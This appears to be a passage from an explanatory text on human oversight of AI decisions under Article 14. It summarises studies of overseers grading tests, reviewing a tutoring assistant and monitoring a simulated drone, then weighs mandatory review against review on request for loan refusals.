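Article 14 assigns people to oversee AI systems, work that can be frustrating. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. The researchers told them that university rules required a human check.

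Participants often tried to check every test, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches, such as looking for points the AI had probably awarded wrongly, concentrating on borderline grades, or choosing tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Choosing enjoyable tests might keep an overseer motivated, but it would do little to correct the AI's mistakes on dull ones.

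The participants wanted a clear role, more insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other overseers and the AI. They then designed paper prototypes of an interface to meet these needs. The workshops did not test whether such an interface would help people find more errors.

A longer study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, October 2026), tried out some of these ideas in a real job. For three months, eight tutors of a university statistics course reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, which 159 students used. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week.

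The tutors found the workload mostly tolerable and felt free to do the task their own way. But they found the task repetitive, missed contact with students and other tutors, and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. The researchers then made six changes to the interface. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the work more stimulating, and a sharing feature gave them a sense of community.

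The tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered, and their doubt was partly justified. The team used the feedback to update the AI only once, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before it influenced what students saw. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot fix this, and that overseers need to see what their interventions do to the system and to the people affected. The study covered only eight tutors on one course, so it cannot show how common these complaints are, but it would not be surprising to hear them from a bank officer who never learns what happened to an applicant.

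### Responsibility without a choice

Overseers also give an organisation someone to hold responsible. The organisation can make their job easier by removing dangerous options, but if it removes too many, they have nothing left to decide.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people who monitored a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten critical situations, such as bad weather, the screen showed six actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available. It always left the correct action available, except in the last situation, where every action led to a crash.

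Afterwards, participants who had been left with one action felt less responsible than those in the other groups. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Participants with two available actions felt about as responsible as those with six.

Participants with only one available action made more accurate decisions than the other groups, while those with two did no better than those with six. In this experiment, restricting the overseer's options improved safety only when it removed the choice that made people feel responsible. If a single safe action is known in advance, the organisation might as well let the system take it.

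Participants could still reject the only available action, but every group rejected all actions in less than 4% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice, because doing nothing could not save the drone. They warn that designers might offer such choices to make an overseer look responsible. A loan officer who can only confirm a refusal or leave the file unfinished is in a similar position.

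The participants were not trained overseers, no real drone crashed, and the study measured only how responsible they felt. An overseer can feel responsible for a decision they had no real chance to correct, and an employer could take advantage of that.

### The case for mandatory review

Mandatory review can protect people who would not ask for it, including those who do not know that software made the decision. It can also happen before the decision takes effect. Ana might have received her loan on time if a competent officer had checked the phone bill before the bank refused her. The property owners similarly objected to having to correct the city's mistakes themselves.

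Someone who oversees the whole system can also see patterns that no single applicant can. A stranger's debt on one woman's record looks like an isolated error, but 50 such cases suggest a fault in how the software matches names.

The main objection to mandatory review is that there may be too many cases. Reviewers often miss errors, as the testers who approved dangerous commands did, and a large caseload leaves less time for each decision. Reviewers might then sign every file with little scrutiny. Mandatory review also means that a stranger looks at people's files whether they want it or not, which matters if the files contain medical or other intimate details.

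### The case for review on request

When review happens on request, staff spend their time on cases where somebody believes there is a mistake. That person can also supply information that the system lacked, such as proof that they never had the phone contract. People who are satisfied with the automated decision, or who would rather not have a person read their file, do not have to request a review.

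It might also be better work for the reviewer. The tutors missed contact with the people affected and could not see what their feedback changed. An officer who handles Ana's appeal deals with a particular person and finds out whether the bank lends her the money. However, none of these studies compared the two arrangements.

Whether review on request corrects more mistakes than review of every decision depends heavily on who asks. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 loans, 50 of them wrongly, and has 50 hours of staff time for reviews. If officers check every refusal, they have three minutes for each. If they correct 20% of the errors at that speed, ten people get their loans.

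Now suppose the officers review cases only on request, and 100 people ask, including 20 of the 50 whom the bank wrongly refused. The officers have half an hour for each case. If they correct 70% of the wrong refusals they review, 14 people get their loans. But if only ten of the wrongly refused applicants ask, the same rate yields seven corrections, fewer than under mandatory review.

Review on request corrects more errors than mandatory review if *r* × *c*₂ > *c*₁, where *r* is the share of wrongly refused people who ask for review, *c*₁ is the share of errors that officers correct when they check everyone, and *c*₂ is the share they correct in requested reviews. With the figures above, at least 29% of the wrongly refused applicants have to ask. This comparison leaves out correct refusals that officers wrongly reverse, a risk that mandatory review creates for all 950 correctly refused applicants.

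The total number of errors corrected also doesn't show who benefits. If confident applicants with some legal knowledge ask for review most often, review on request could correct more errors overall but leave those affecting the most vulnerable people uncorrected.

Organisations can combine the two designs, and lenders covered by both laws will have to provide for both from December 2027. A bank could review any refusal on request and also check a sample of the others, with more checks where the software is uncertain or may treat some groups worse. The EDPS cautions that sampling usually finds mistakes only after they have done harm, and that people outside the sample may get no help. The bank could reduce this problem by acting on what it finds in the sample. If the software turns out to confuse people who share a name, for example, the bank can reopen every such refusal, including those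 of people who never complained.
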